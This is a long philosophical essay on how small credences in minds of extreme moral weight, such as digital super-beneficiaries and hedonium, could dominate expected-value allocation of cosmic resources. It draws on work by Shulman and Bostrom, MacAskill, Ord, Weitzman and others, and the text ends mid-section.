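# Small credences in minds of extreme moral weight and the allocation of cosmic resources

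## Moral weight, expected value and the reachable universe

The moral weight of a being is how much its interests count compared with a human's. Researchers who compare charities use moral weights to ask, for example, how many hens would have to live better for the gain to equal one extra year of healthy human life. A civilization able to settle other star systems would face the same question on a far larger scale. It could use its huge but finite stock of matter and energy to support humans, other animals, conscious software if such a thing is possible, or minds that nobody has thought of yet. It would probably be unsure how much each of them matters.

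A standard way to choose under uncertainty is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the products, and take the option with the highest sum. Using this method to allocate cosmic resources can mean giving all of them to a kind of mind that almost certainly matters very little but might matter enormously. Philosophers disagree about whether to accept this odd result or change the method.

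### What makes up a moral weight

In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, the philosopher Shelly Kagan says that a being has moral standing if it counts morally at all. Most accounts hold that this requires welfare, meaning that the being's life can go better or worse for it. The debate about machines is usually over whether they could be conscious, although *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that some accounts of moral status do not require consciousness.

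Individuals may differ in their welfare range, which is the difference between the best and worst states an individual can be in at a given time. In *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project*, written for the research group Rethink Priorities, Bob Fischer compares welfare to water and individuals to buckets of different sizes. In his example, which uses made-up numbers, humans have a range of 100 units and chickens have a tenth of that, from −5 to +5. The average hen in a conventional cage is at −2.5, halfway between neutral and her worst state. In an aviary she is at −1.25, so the move gains her 1.25 units. A year of healthy human life counts as the full 100 units because the health statistics Fischer borrows do not allow for human states worse than death. Moving one hen for a year is therefore worth 0.0125 healthy human years, and moving eighty hens for a year is worth one.

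Fischer assumes here that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. Kagan calls this assumption unitarianism and rejects it. He defends a hierarchy of moral status, on which a hen's pain counts for less than an equally bad human pain. He argues that the features that give a being moral standing come in degrees, and that without some special explanation to the contrary, a being with more of them should count for more. If a hen had a fifth of a human's status, it would take 400 hens to match the healthy human year, rather than the 80 that unitarianism implies. Kagan accepts that, by the same argument, there could be "superior beings" with a higher status than ours, a thought he finds humbling but not unacceptable. His case is far from settled, and Willem van der Deijl rejects two of its central premises in a review essay on Kagan's book.

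Moral weight is roughly standing (0 or 1), times welfare range relative to a human's, times status relative to a human's. A being with standing, fifty times the human welfare range and twice the human status would weigh 100 times as much as a human. Higher status might also bring separate duties and rights that no multiplier captures. Welfare range is only a capacity. A being that can enjoy a great deal may also be able to suffer a great deal, so its weight turns into positive value only if its life goes well.

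Nobody knows these numbers precisely. Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* describes its own figures for farmed animals as placeholders, though the best available. Anyone estimating the weight of a mind that does not exist yet has much less evidence, because biologists can at least study farmed animals.

### Weight per unit of resource

A civilization with a fixed energy supply can get less total moral weight from heavy minds than from lighter ones that use less energy. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 months of life instead of one, so each digital mind uses 1/120 as much energy as a human. Suppose, pessimistically, that each has only a tenth of a human's moral weight. Suppose also that a giant mind has the moral weight of 1,000 humans but uses as much energy as 100,000. The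 table shows what each kind of mind yields from an energy supply that could support a million humans.

| Kind of mind | Weight per mind | Energy per mind | Number of minds | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Giant mind | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Small digital mind | 0.1 | 1/120 | 120,000,000 | 12,000,000 |

The giant mind has by far the highest moral weight but ranks last in weight per unit of energy. The digital minds rank first, although each counts for a tenth of a person. These figures are hypothetical, and the order would change if weight grew faster than energy use as minds got bigger. Shulman and Bostrom suspect it would be something of a coincidence if minds of roughly human size were the most efficient.

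### Credence, prospects and expected value

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Someone who is 30% confident that a program is conscious has a credence of 0.3 that it is. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) defines a prospect as a set of possible outcomes together with their probabilities, which add up to 1. The expected value of a prospect is the sum of the values of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

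An expected moral weight works the same way. Take a program and someone with a credence of 0.6 that it has no welfare at all, 0.3 that it weighs half as much as a human, and 0.1 that it weighs twice as much. The expected weight is

0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.35.

More than half of that total comes from the least likely possibility. If the last weight is raised from 2 to 200 and the credences stay the same, the expected weight rises to 20.15. The program then counts for about twenty people, even though the person doing the calculation thinks it most likely counts for nothing.

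MacAskill derives numbers for value from comparisons between gambles. He gives extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future a value of 1. Any other future has the value *p* if getting it for certain is as good as a gamble with probability *p* of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. So a future is less than half as good as the best one if a coin flip between the best one and extinction would be better than getting that future for certain. The method works only for moral views that can rank every pair of prospects and whose rankings satisfy the other axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory, which are transitivity, continuity and independence. For such views, maximizing expected value is not an additional requirement, because the values are defined so that the better prospect always has the higher expected value.

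The other approach treats value as an amount of something in the world, such as total well-being, and then asks separately whether an agent ought to maximize its expectation. Two people can agree that one outcome contains a trillion times as much well-being as another and still disagree about what risks to take for it. Proposals to ignore very small probabilities, or to be cautious about risk, need value in this sense, because MacAskill's definition leaves no separate question about whether to maximize expected value.

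### How much there is to allocate

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so some galaxies are permanently out of reach from Earth. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord uses "affectable universe" for the region that a light signal sent now could eventually reach. This region is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, and it holds less than 5% of the currently observable galaxies. Ord estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars, and MacAskill uses a figure of 10^22 stars.

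That is an upper limit, and the usable amount could be far smaller. The reachable volume scales with the cube of travel speed, so ships with a top speed of a tenth of the speed of light would reach only a thousandth as much matter. About 98% of all matter is either dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies, and Ord doubts that a civilization could do much with either. But the available energy may be much greater than starlight alone would suggest, because stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. These estimates assume the standard cosmological model, which Ord describes as well supported but not settled.

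Ord calculates that the affectable universe loses about one part in 5 billion of its volume each year. A civilization that delayed expansion by a million years to work out which minds matter would therefore lose only roughly 0.02% of the galaxies it could have affected.

MacAskill worries that competition will make waiting impossible. If a settled star system is easier to defend than to attack, whoever arrives first can keep it, and the first wave of the fastest self-replicating probes might gain permanent control of nearly everything. He thinks this could start within years or decades if AI drives an industrial explosion. A first-come rule could then give a very small group most of the universe. Dividing resources equally among everyone alive might instead give much of them to people who would waste them. The argument about competition depends heavily on the guess that defence is easier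 than attack, which nobody can currently check.

Distance would make early choices harder to undo. Ord calculates that a ship that travels more than half the radius of the affectable universe can never return to Earth or get a message back to it, and only about 2 billion of the affectable universe's 20 billion galaxies lie within that limit. In roughly 150 billion years, even neighbouring groups of galaxies will lose contact with one another. After that, nobody outside a group could correct the values or instructions its settlers had brought with them.

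### The allocation problem

Call the total stock of resources *R*. A civilization divides it among *n* kinds of minds, and kind *i* gets the share *x*ᵢ, where the shares add up to 1. Let *w*ᵢ be the moral weight that kind *i* yields per unit of resource, supposing that its members live good lives. The total value is then

*V* = *R* × (*x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + … + *x*ₙ*w*ₙ).

If the weights are uncertain, replacing each *w*ᵢ with its expected value gives the expected value of the whole allocation. With the hypothetical energy figures above, humans yield 1 per unit and small digital minds yield 12, so an even split between them yields 6.5 per unit.

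Under the formula, value is linear in resources, so twice the resources, used in the same way, produce twice the value. The value each parcel of resources contributes also doesn't depend on what happens elsewhere. Errors about the size of the stock therefore don't change how allocations rank. If *R* is a thousand times smaller than Ord's ceiling, the value of every allocation falls by the same factor of a thousand.

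Total utilitarianism is the standard example of a linear view. It ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being in them, so a second galaxy full of happy people adds as much as the first did. On this view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. MacAskill adds that value is only approximately linear in resources, because a larger civilization may get more out of each star through specialization and trade, but he expects such effects to level off at very large scales. Many other moral views are not linear. On a view that values average well-being, for example, a second galaxy of equally happy people adds nothing.

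Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to digital minds that are far better at turning resources into well-being, and giving the digital minds 99.99% and humans the remaining 0.01%. For a total utilitarian, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. From an ordinary human point of view, they suggest, it may be at least 90% as desirable as giving humans everything, because a ten-thousandth of such wealth would still be many times more than humanity has today. Most people's concern for human welfare would be nearly satisfied long before the galaxies ran out, so a linear view, which has no such limit, is strange by everyday standards.

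### Utility monsters

Robert Nozick introduced beings with outsized claims into moral philosophy in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), as an objection to utilitarianism. He imagined a "utility monster" that gains more happiness from any resources than everyone else loses by giving them up. Utilitarianism seems to require giving the monster everything, and Nozick found it unacceptable that people should all be "sacrificed in the monster's maw".

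Derek Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, argued that the utility monster is no test of a moral principle because nobody can imagine its life even dimly. To deserve all of humanity's resources, the monster would need a life millions of times as much worth living as anyone else's. Parfit then offered a version that people can imagine, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, with nothing in them but "muzak and potatoes". If this population is large enough, its total happiness exceeds that of ten billion people with excellent lives. Parfit gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that the larger population's existence would therefore be better, and he thought that avoiding this conclusion meant giving up the principle that a greater total is always better.

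Parfit also noted that, with the world's actual resources, a vast population of drab lives would not produce the greatest total well-being, because each life uses a good deal just to reach the level where it becomes worth living. He did not think this rescued the total principle, since a principle that gives the wrong answer in a merely possible case is still open to objection. But this overhead is decisive for an allocation, and minds that need very few resources would remove most of it.

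Parfit's reply to Nozick is less reassuring for a civilization that is unsure of its moral and scientific beliefs, because such a civilization needs only some credence that a life like the monster's is possible, and an estimate of that life's value to multiply by the credence. It can do this without imagining the life from the inside. Shulman and Bostrom think that Parfit's huge population is one of several ways to get extreme benefits out of limited resources. They drop the word "monster" as pejorative and write of "super-beneficiaries", which are superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources, and "super-patients", which have a higher moral status than humans.

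## Which minds might have extreme moral weight

Nobody has studied a mind that matters a million times as much as a human, so any credence in such minds must rest on argument and indirect evidence. Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. They say much less about super-patients, because some philosophers believe that humans already have "full moral status", which no being can exceed. Their main argument requires only super-beneficiaries with the same moral status as humans.

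For an allocation, a path matters only if it raises weight per unit of resource. Some of the nine don't.

### Numbers, speed and cheap living

Software is easy to copy, so digital minds could come to outnumber people within a fraction of a human lifetime. Shulman and Bostrom list this reproductive capacity as their first path to super-beneficiaries. Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, replies that this confuses individuals with populations. A super-beneficiary is an individual, so a huge population might produce most of the world's well-being without containing one, and might even use more resources per unit of well-being than people do.

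The objection is correct, and it also limits what population forecasts can show. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) thinks there could be billions of digital minds by 2050. This forecast counts AI systems with observable traits such as stable goals and general intelligence, and Shiller treats how much welfare they might have as a separate question.

Running a mind faster has a similar drawback. Computer chips switch millions of times faster than human nerve cells fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. But Shulman and Bostrom expect that doubling the speed would take close to twice the hardware, and more than that near the limits of the technology. Each mind would then have more experience per calendar year, but a civilization would get about the same total experience from its hardware.

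Needing fewer resources to live raises a mind's moral weight per unit of resource. A digital mind needs no food or medicine, and virtual goods cost less than houses and cars. Mathers notes that Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence for the size of this advantage beyond the expectation that hardware will keep getting cheaper.

Engineers could also remove the mechanisms that limit human pleasure, such as boredom and tolerance, so that a mind spent all its time near the top of its range. Shulman and Bostrom call this hedonic skew. It can at most raise a mind's average moment to the level of its best one. If a person's average moment is a tenth as pleasant as their best, staying at that best level permanently would be a tenfold gain.

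### Stronger feelings, stronger preferences, larger and smaller minds

The argument for pleasures beyond the human range starts from evolution. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no meal or mating affects those chances as much per second. Natural selection may therefore have given humans pains more intense than any of their pleasures. An engineer could build a mind whose pleasures were as rewarding as the worst torture is bad. But this argument only supports pleasures as intense as the worst existing pains. Shulman and Bostrom mention more extreme bliss as a possibility but don't argue for it separately.

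If well-being consists in getting what one wants, a mind might matter more because it wants things more strongly. But "more strongly" is hard to define. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function represents an agent's choices between gambles, and multiplying all the utilities by 1,000 leaves every choice the same. An agent's choices therefore show how strongly it wants one thing compared with another, but not whether it wants things more strongly than a different agent does. The economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain assumptions, the best way to combine several agents' preferences is a weighted sum of their utilities, but his theorem does not determine the weights.

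Choosing weights that give every agent an equal say would rule out most super-beneficiaries of this type. Shulman and Bostrom object that a digital thermostat might then get as much say as a person. Equal weights would also ignore emotion, which people ordinarily use to judge how badly someone wants something. But Mathers objects that Shulman and Bostrom never really argue that superhumanly strong preferences are possible, and this seems fair. Anyone who includes such preferences has to set an exchange rate between the preferences of different minds, and if they can choose the rate freely, they can give a mind's preferences any weight.

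Mind scale, the last of the nine paths, has the widest consequences. Larger minds take more resources to build and presumably matter more, so efficiency depends on whether their moral importance grows faster than the resources they need. Suppose welfare grows with the square root of the resources used. If a civilization divides the resources for one human-sized mind among a million tiny ones, each has a thousandth of a human's welfare, and together they have 1,000 times as much as the human. Now suppose welfare grows as resources to the power of 1.5. Pooling the resources for a million human-sized minds then produces one giant mind with the welfare of a billion people, again a 1,000-fold gain. These exponents are invented, but the gain keeps rising as minds shrink in the first case or grow in the second, until they are too small to feel anything or too big to build.

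Human-sized minds would be the most efficient only if the relationship changed near the human scale, for instance because of a threshold there. Shulman and Bostrom find that coincidence suspicious, though less surprising on accounts that define well-being by reference to human nature. They add that even if the human brain had the ideal size, it probably wouldn't have the ideal structure. Much of the cortex handles detailed vision, yet blind people seem just as aware as sighted people and have the same moral status. These are good reasons to doubt that human minds are the most efficient possible, but they don't establish how much more efficient a mind could be, and the factor could be three or a billion.

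### Hedonium

In a 2012 blog post, Carl Shulman imagined hardware designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy. According to the EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry, he introduced the word "hedonium" for matter arranged in this way, and "dolorium" for its painful counterpart. The more general idea is an optimized substrate, meaning matter arranged to yield the most valuable experience per unit of resource, whatever makes experience valuable.

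Hedonium need not be intense. Knutsson (2017), replying to Shulman, points out that a hedonistic utilitarian wants the largest sum of pleasure, which might come from enormous numbers of mild pleasures side by side. Hedonium also need not resemble a person. In an essay with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill suggests that the most efficient arrangement could be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief and simple experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. On a linear view, the best future would contain as many copies as possible of whichever arrangement is best.

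Shulman asked whether optimized hardware could produce as much pleasure per joule as pain, and his default guess was that it could. Knutsson doubts that the question means anything until someone explains what a unit of pleasure is. He compares it to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient.

### How much human experiences vary

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that the value of different uses of resources is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few uses are far better than almost all the rest. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations follow this pattern. To suggest that experiences might too, they quote two writers, though they suspect both of exaggerating. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life.

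They also cite a survey from Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023). Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. The hypothesis is that the most intense pleasures and pains open to humans are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest, and that they happen often enough to matter for policy. To test it, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy used 110 responses collected in 2019 on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They discarded 13 that probably came from bots or people who weren't answering seriously. The remaining 97 respondents recalled their most and second most intense pleasures and pains, rated them from 0 to 10, and said how many times more intense the top experience was than the second.

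The median ratio was 2 for both pleasure and pain. After the researchers removed six answers of 100 or more, the remaining ratios still went as high as 50 for pain and 99 for pleasure. If each step down from the most intense experience halved the intensity, six or seven steps would cover a hundredfold range. But nobody reported on those lower steps, and the gap between the two most intense experiences of a lifetime is probably larger than the gap between the thirtieth and the thirty-first.

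Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also simulated people whose experiences followed either a normal distribution or a lognormal one, in which extremes are more common. The lognormal version fitted the answers better. However, they tried only these two distributions, and they rescaled everything to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison covers the shape of the answers but not the size of the ratios.

The median ratings were 9.6 for people's worst pain and 8 for their next worst, which would make the worst only 1.2 times as intense, a much smaller ratio than their direct comparisons implied. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy infer that small differences near the top of a 0–10 scale represent large differences in intensity. They acknowledge that hyperbole, trouble with numbers and unreliable memories could also have distorted the answers.

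Even if they are right, a hundredfold range in human experience is far smaller than the gap between a human and a mind that matters a million times as much. The survey bears more directly on hedonic skew. If the best human moments are 100 times as intense as mild ones, a mind that stayed at the human maximum all the time would do far better than any person.

### What experts expect

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 specialists in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 people in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. They were told to assume that the first conscious AI is created by 2040 and is based on machine learning. They then estimated what share of all digital welfare, ten years after that AI's creation, would come from minds with more than 1,000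 times a typical human's capacity for welfare. The most common answer was 0% and the median was 7.5%, but a minority gave much higher estimates, which raised the mean to 23.1%.

Some participants thought that such minds would have either almost none of the total or almost all of it. This is plausible because if one digital mind in a thousand had 1,000 times human capacity and the others were at the human level, that one would have just over half the total. Participants who took super-beneficiaries seriously saw no clear upper limit on digital welfare, and expected fast hardware to produce more experience per second. Humans might already be super-beneficiaries compared with insects. Utilitarians might also build such minds on purpose.

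Sceptics doubted that developers could manage it within ten years or would have any commercial reason to try. Both are good reasons for a low forecast, but they matter little for a civilization that has billions of years and sets out to create value. Other objections would still apply to such a civilization. Some participants questioned whether "1,000 times a human's capacity" means anything. Others argued that extra processing power might bring more sophisticated behaviour without a proportional gain in the capacity to feel.

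That last point counts against giant minds but favours swarms of small ones. Caviola and Saad told their survey participants to ignore minds with much less than human capacity, so the results can't show what experts think of swarms. They also warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

### Arguments for a ceiling

Shulman and Bostrom say that a larger mind could be "more conscious" and so contain a greater amount of maximally intense feeling, even if no feeling can be more intense than one that takes up all of a mind's attention. The extra feeling would come from mind scale, meaning extra hardware, so it would improve weight per unit of resource only if feeling grew faster than resource use.

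Some Epicureans set the limit much lower. They hold that pleasure reaches its maximum when pain is completely absent, a view Magnus Vinding mentions in a 2022 reply published by the Center for Reducing Suffering. If so, no engineered mind could be better off than a perfectly contented person, although its suffering might have no such limit.

Physics must impose some limit, because a joule can power only so many computations. In a brain, nerve cells have to pause after firing, which restricts how often patterns of activity can repeat. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy accept this but point out that we can't infer from it where the limit on experience lies. They also consider the argument that intense feelings use energy, so natural selection should have made them only as strong as they needed to be. That is a reason to expect modest capacities in animals, but an engineer who wanted intense feelings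 would have no such reason to limit them. Moral weight per joule depends both on how many computations a joule can power and on how much welfare each computation produces, and no accepted theory puts a limit on the welfare per computation.

If humans have full moral status, no mind can have a higher status, which rules out super-patients. Super-beneficiaries are still possible, because a mind with the same status as a human could have a wider welfare range or need far less energy.

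Mathers doubts that one mind's best pleasure can be more intense than another's. Philosophers have no settled way to compare intensities between individuals, and one of the methods Mathers considers best implies that all minds capable of pleasure and pain have the same maximum intensity. A commenter on Mathers's post replied that some comparisons look possible. Someone could change a digital copy of a human brain in small steps, each of which clearly made its experiences more intense. The final version's experiences would be more intense than the original's, though perhaps not by any definite ratio.

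The same commenter found a problem with giving everyone the same maximum. Suppose one person's worst suffering is 20 times as intense as their greatest pleasure, and another person's is 40 times as intense. If zero means the same for both, a scale that equates their greatest pleasures can't also equate their worst suffering. Mathers conceded that this probably rules out the simple version of the idea.

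Gómez-Emilsson and Percy try to define intensity by counting noticeable differences. In their thought experiment, an experimenter adds pain to a neutral state until the subject notices a difference, counts that as one step, and repeats this until the subject passes out or stops noticing differences. A wider range of experience means more steps. But Knutsson argues that nobody knows what a just noticeable difference would be for optimized hardware. A machine built to maximize the count might reach an enormous total without seeming to suffer especially badly. If no number correctly states how much more intense one mind's pleasure is than another's, extreme weights are undefined rather than improbable, and expected weight can't be calculated.

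The other ceilings mostly apply to individual minds, so they may not help much in allocating resources. If every conscious mind had the same maximum intensity, the smallest one would have the most moral weight per unit of resource. A mind that felt as much as a human on a billionth of the energy would have a billion times as much per joule. Ruling this out would require showing that consciousness needs some minimum amount of resources. Shulman and Bostrom note that many theories of consciousness precise enough to apply to computers seem to imply that extremely simple systems are conscious. Those theories may be wrong, but while they remain in contention, a credence of exactly zero in extreme weight per unit of resource is hard to defend. None of this evidence can settle whether the credence should be one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

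### How the answer depends on the account of well-being

Hedonism leads most directly to extreme moral weights. Pummer (2017) defines it as the view that pleasure is the only thing that is good in itself for individuals, and pain the only thing that is bad. Hedonium would produce exactly what hedonists value with the fewest possible resources, provided that hardware can be conscious and that pleasure comes in quantities that can be added together.

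On preference accounts, well-being consists in getting what one wants, so minds that are easy to satisfy need the fewest resources to be well off. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a mind that wants only that there be at least fourteen stars. That preference is already satisfied, so the only resources needed are those that run the mind. Some philosophers would exclude such a preference as unreasonable, as they do an obsession with counting blades of grass. Others count only preferences that the individual endorses. Shulman and Bostrom think designers could probably meet these conditions by giving digital minds ordinary human desires, such as those for love and knowledge, and satisfying them in virtual reality.

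Preferences might not require consciousness, which would remove one reason to doubt that machines could have them. Caviola and Saad's participants gave a median probability of 10% that a computer without any subjective experience could have welfare, although some said they had hardly thought about the question before.

Objective-list accounts add goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement. Digital minds might pursue far more elaborate projects than any human, or keep deeper friendships for far longer. Some of these goods have a maximum. For example, a mind that has never done anything wrong can't improve on its record. Mathers adds that the best lives may need a balance of goods, which a mind that never tired of one pleasure would have little reason to seek.

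Much then depends on how the goods combine. Pummer notes that most philosophers who accept several basic goods include pleasure among them. If the goods add up, enough pleasure can make up for the absence of all the others, and hedonium could have the most value on these accounts too. If they multiply, as in a simple model that MacAskill and Moorhouse use for the value of the future, a mind with no knowledge or friendship has zero value however blissful it is.

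MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that rival accounts of wellbeing have similar practical implications today, because money, health and education help people on all of them. The accounts would disagree much more about what a civilization should do if it could design minds from scratch. Filling the universe with what they call "happiness machines" could be close to the best possible outcome if hedonism is true, but could lose almost everything of value if an objective-list account is true.

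## How a small credence comes to decide the whole allocation

A civilization that can't rule out happiness machines still has to decide what share of its resources to give them. Suppose it has only two options. Giving everything to human-like lives yields value 1 for certain. Giving everything to an optimized substrate yields a trillion with a credence of one in a million, and otherwise 0. It is easy to arrive at a credence this small. Someone who thinks the substrate would matter this much only if six independent claims were all true, and who gives each claim a one-in-ten chance, has a credence of one in a million.

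### The corner solution

The substrate's expected value is 10^−6 × 10^12 = 10^6, against 1 for human-like lives. Value is linear in resources, so if the substrate gets a share *x* and human-like lives get the rest, the expected value is

(1 − *x*) × 1 + *x* × 10^6 = 1 + 999,999*x*.

Expected value rises steadily with *x*, the substrate's share, so the best share is 1. Economists call this a corner solution, because the best choice lies at the edge of the possible range. Keeping back 1% for human-like lives would secure a value of 0.01 but reduce the expected value from the substrate by 10,000. The substrate therefore gets everything, which leaves a 99.9999% chance that the universe holds nothing of value.

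Someone who simply maximizes expected value has no reason to accept Shulman and Bostrom's compromise of keeping 0.01% of resources for humans, even though that may seem a small sacrifice to avoid an empty universe.

The two options tie when the credence is one in a trillion. The substrate gets all the resources if the credence is higher than that and none if it is lower. Two civilizations with credences of 1.1 and 0.9 in a trillion would therefore fill their universes with entirely different things, despite having almost the same beliefs.

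Under expected value maximization, a guaranteed outcome has no extra value for being guaranteed. If exactly one of a million candidate substrates would yield 10^12 units of value if given all the resources, and no evidence distinguishes them, an even split produces 10^6 units for certain. Putting everything on one candidate has the same expected value, so the two plans are equally good. But if one candidate turns out to be 1% more likely than the others, maximizing expected value means giving up the guaranteed million and betting everything on that candidate. MacAskill and Moorhouse think two different uses of resources are unlikely ever to tie exactly for first place.

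Research also adds little value. If the civilization could learn for certain, before allocating anything, whether its one substrate matters, its expected value would rise only from 1,000,000 to just under 1,000,001, because the only gain is that it could choose human-like lives if the substrate turned out not to matter. At Ord's rate of loss, one part in 5 billion a year, waiting more than about 5,000 years for the answer would lose more value than the answer would add. Weaker evidence usually wouldn't change the allocation. Even if a discovery made the substrate a thousand times less plausible, its expected value would still be 1,000, compared with 1 for human-like lives.

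### A rival substrate

Now someone proposes a second substrate, which would yield 10^24 but has a credence of one in a trillion. Its expected value is 10^12, a million times that of the first substrate, so it gets all the resources. A third proposal can displace the second in the same way.

| Use of all resources | Credence that it has this value | Value | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like lives | 1 | 1 | 1 |
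| First substrate | 10^−6 | 10^12 | 10^6 |
| Second substrate | 10^−12 | 10^24 | 10^12 |
| Third substrate | 10^−18 | 10^36 | 10^18 |

Each new row multiplies the value by 10^12 but divides the credence by only 10^6. If the rows go on forever, no substrate is the best choice, because the next one always has a higher expected value. Some ways of splitting the resources would have infinite expected value, which causes problems for decision theory.

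The rows might end because physics or the nature of consciousness limits the value per unit of resource. Everything then goes to the last substrate below that limit, which is the one the civilization believes in least. The rows might also continue while the credences start to fall faster, by more than a factor of 10^12 at each step. The best choice is then the last substrate before the faster fall begins. Either way, the allocation depends on a fact about extremely improbable hypotheses, about which the civilization has very little evidence.

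### From a list to a distribution

A civilization might instead spread its credence over every possible weight. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal distribution, is a common choice for quantities that could be off by large factors. Suppose the substrate's weight per unit of resource, relative to human-like lives, has a median of 1 and a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. The substrate is then as likely to be worse than human-like lives as better, with about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 1,000 either way. Someone could hold this opinion without seeming extreme.

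If the natural logarithm of a weight is normally distributed with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the mean weight is exp(*μ* + *σ*²/2). Here *μ* is 0 and *σ* is 3 × ln 10, or about 6.91, so the mean is about 2.3 × 10^10. The tail dominates this mean, although nobody designed the distribution to produce that result. Half of the mean comes from weights above 5 × 10^20, which have a total probability of about 2.5 in a trillion. Weights below a million have a total probability of 97.7% but contribute less than one part in two million of the mean.

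The result is extremely sensitive to the standard deviation. The median weight is 1 in every row of this table.

| Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | Mean weight | Probability of the weights that supply the top half of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 2 in a million |
| 3 | 2.3 × 10^10 | 2.5 in a trillion |
| 4 | 2.6 × 10^18 | 1.6 in 10^20 |

Hardly anyone could say whether their uncertainty about engineered minds spans three orders of magnitude or four, but the mean differs by a factor of about 100 million between the two cases.

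In a Pareto distribution, extreme values are more common still. Suppose the weight is at least 1, and the probability that it exceeds *w* is *w*^−*α*, so that a smaller *α* makes large weights more likely. If *α* is greater than 1, the mean is *α*/(*α* − 1). If *α* is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. When *α* is 1, for instance, weights between 10 and 100 add about 2.3 to the mean, and weights between 100 and 1,000 add another 2.3, as does every tenfold range after that.

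A cap makes the mean finite. The next table treats any weight above the cap as equal to the cap.

| Exponent *α* | Mean with no cap | Mean with a cap of 10^12 | Mean with a cap of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | infinite | 29 | 56 |
| 1/2 | infinite | 2 × 10^6 | 2 × 10^12 |

The cap makes no difference to the mean when the exponent is 2, but it almost completely determines the mean when the exponent is 1/2, where moving the cap from 10^12 to 10^24 makes the mean a million times larger. The last row matches the two substrates above, since a Pareto distribution with exponent 1/2 gives a one-in-a-million chance of a weight over 10^12 and a one-in-a-trillion chance of a weight over 10^24.

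A finite mean offers little reassurance, because it can still be very large. Every lognormal distribution has a finite mean, but when the standard deviation is three orders of magnitude, that mean is about 400 million times the mean of the Pareto distribution with exponent 1 and a cap of 10^24.

### Why doubt about the tail is enough

Suppose the civilization is 99% confident that the right standard deviation is one order of magnitude and gives 1% credence to three. Its overall distribution is a mixture of the two, with a mean of 0.99 × 14 + 0.01 × 2.3 × 10^10, or about 230 million, of which the hypothesis it favours contributes about 14. Similarly, a one-in-a-billion credence in a Pareto distribution with an infinite mean makes the overall mean infinite. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this point about the value of different uses of resources. Anyone who gives some credence to a fat-tailed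 distribution, in which extreme values become improbable only slowly, has an overall distribution that is also fat-tailed.

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asked how much people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption about two centuries from now. The extra unit would be worth most to people whom a catastrophe had left with almost nothing. Weitzman assumed that economic growth, after climate damage, follows a distribution of known shape, but that researchers have to estimate its width from a limited number of observations. If the shape is a bell curve, averaging over the possible widths gives a Student-t distribution, which looks much the same in the middle but has tails that shrink more slowly, like those of a Pareto distribution. The value of the extra unit rises exponentially as economic growth worsens,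 while the probability falls much more slowly, so the expected value is infinite. More observations make the tails thinner, but no finite number of them makes the expected value finite.

The same mathematics applies to moral weight. If the logarithm of a weight follows a bell curve, and the civilization has to estimate the curve's width as Weitzman does, the expected weight is infinite.

Weitzman made the climate answer finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, tied to the value society puts on its own survival. But the answer then depended heavily on that value, which nobody knows and which might be enormous. The infinity also disappears if the prior probability falls fast enough at very large widths. Weitzman replied that the result would then depend on that prior instead.

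In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), the economist William Nordhaus agreed that the choice of distribution matters but concluded that Weitzman's result holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. According to Dethier, in *Methodologies of Uncertainty*, he and Weitzman disagreed less about the evidence than about how climate economics ought to be done. Climate economists have temperature records, but there are no observations of the moral weight of engineered minds, so conclusions about it depend even more on the assumptions.

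### Should credence fall as fast as weight rises?

*Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2011) compares how fast probabilities fall with how fast damages rise in the extreme tail. A natural objection to the worked case is that the credence should fall at least as fast as the weight rises, because the more extreme a claim is, the less anyone should believe it.

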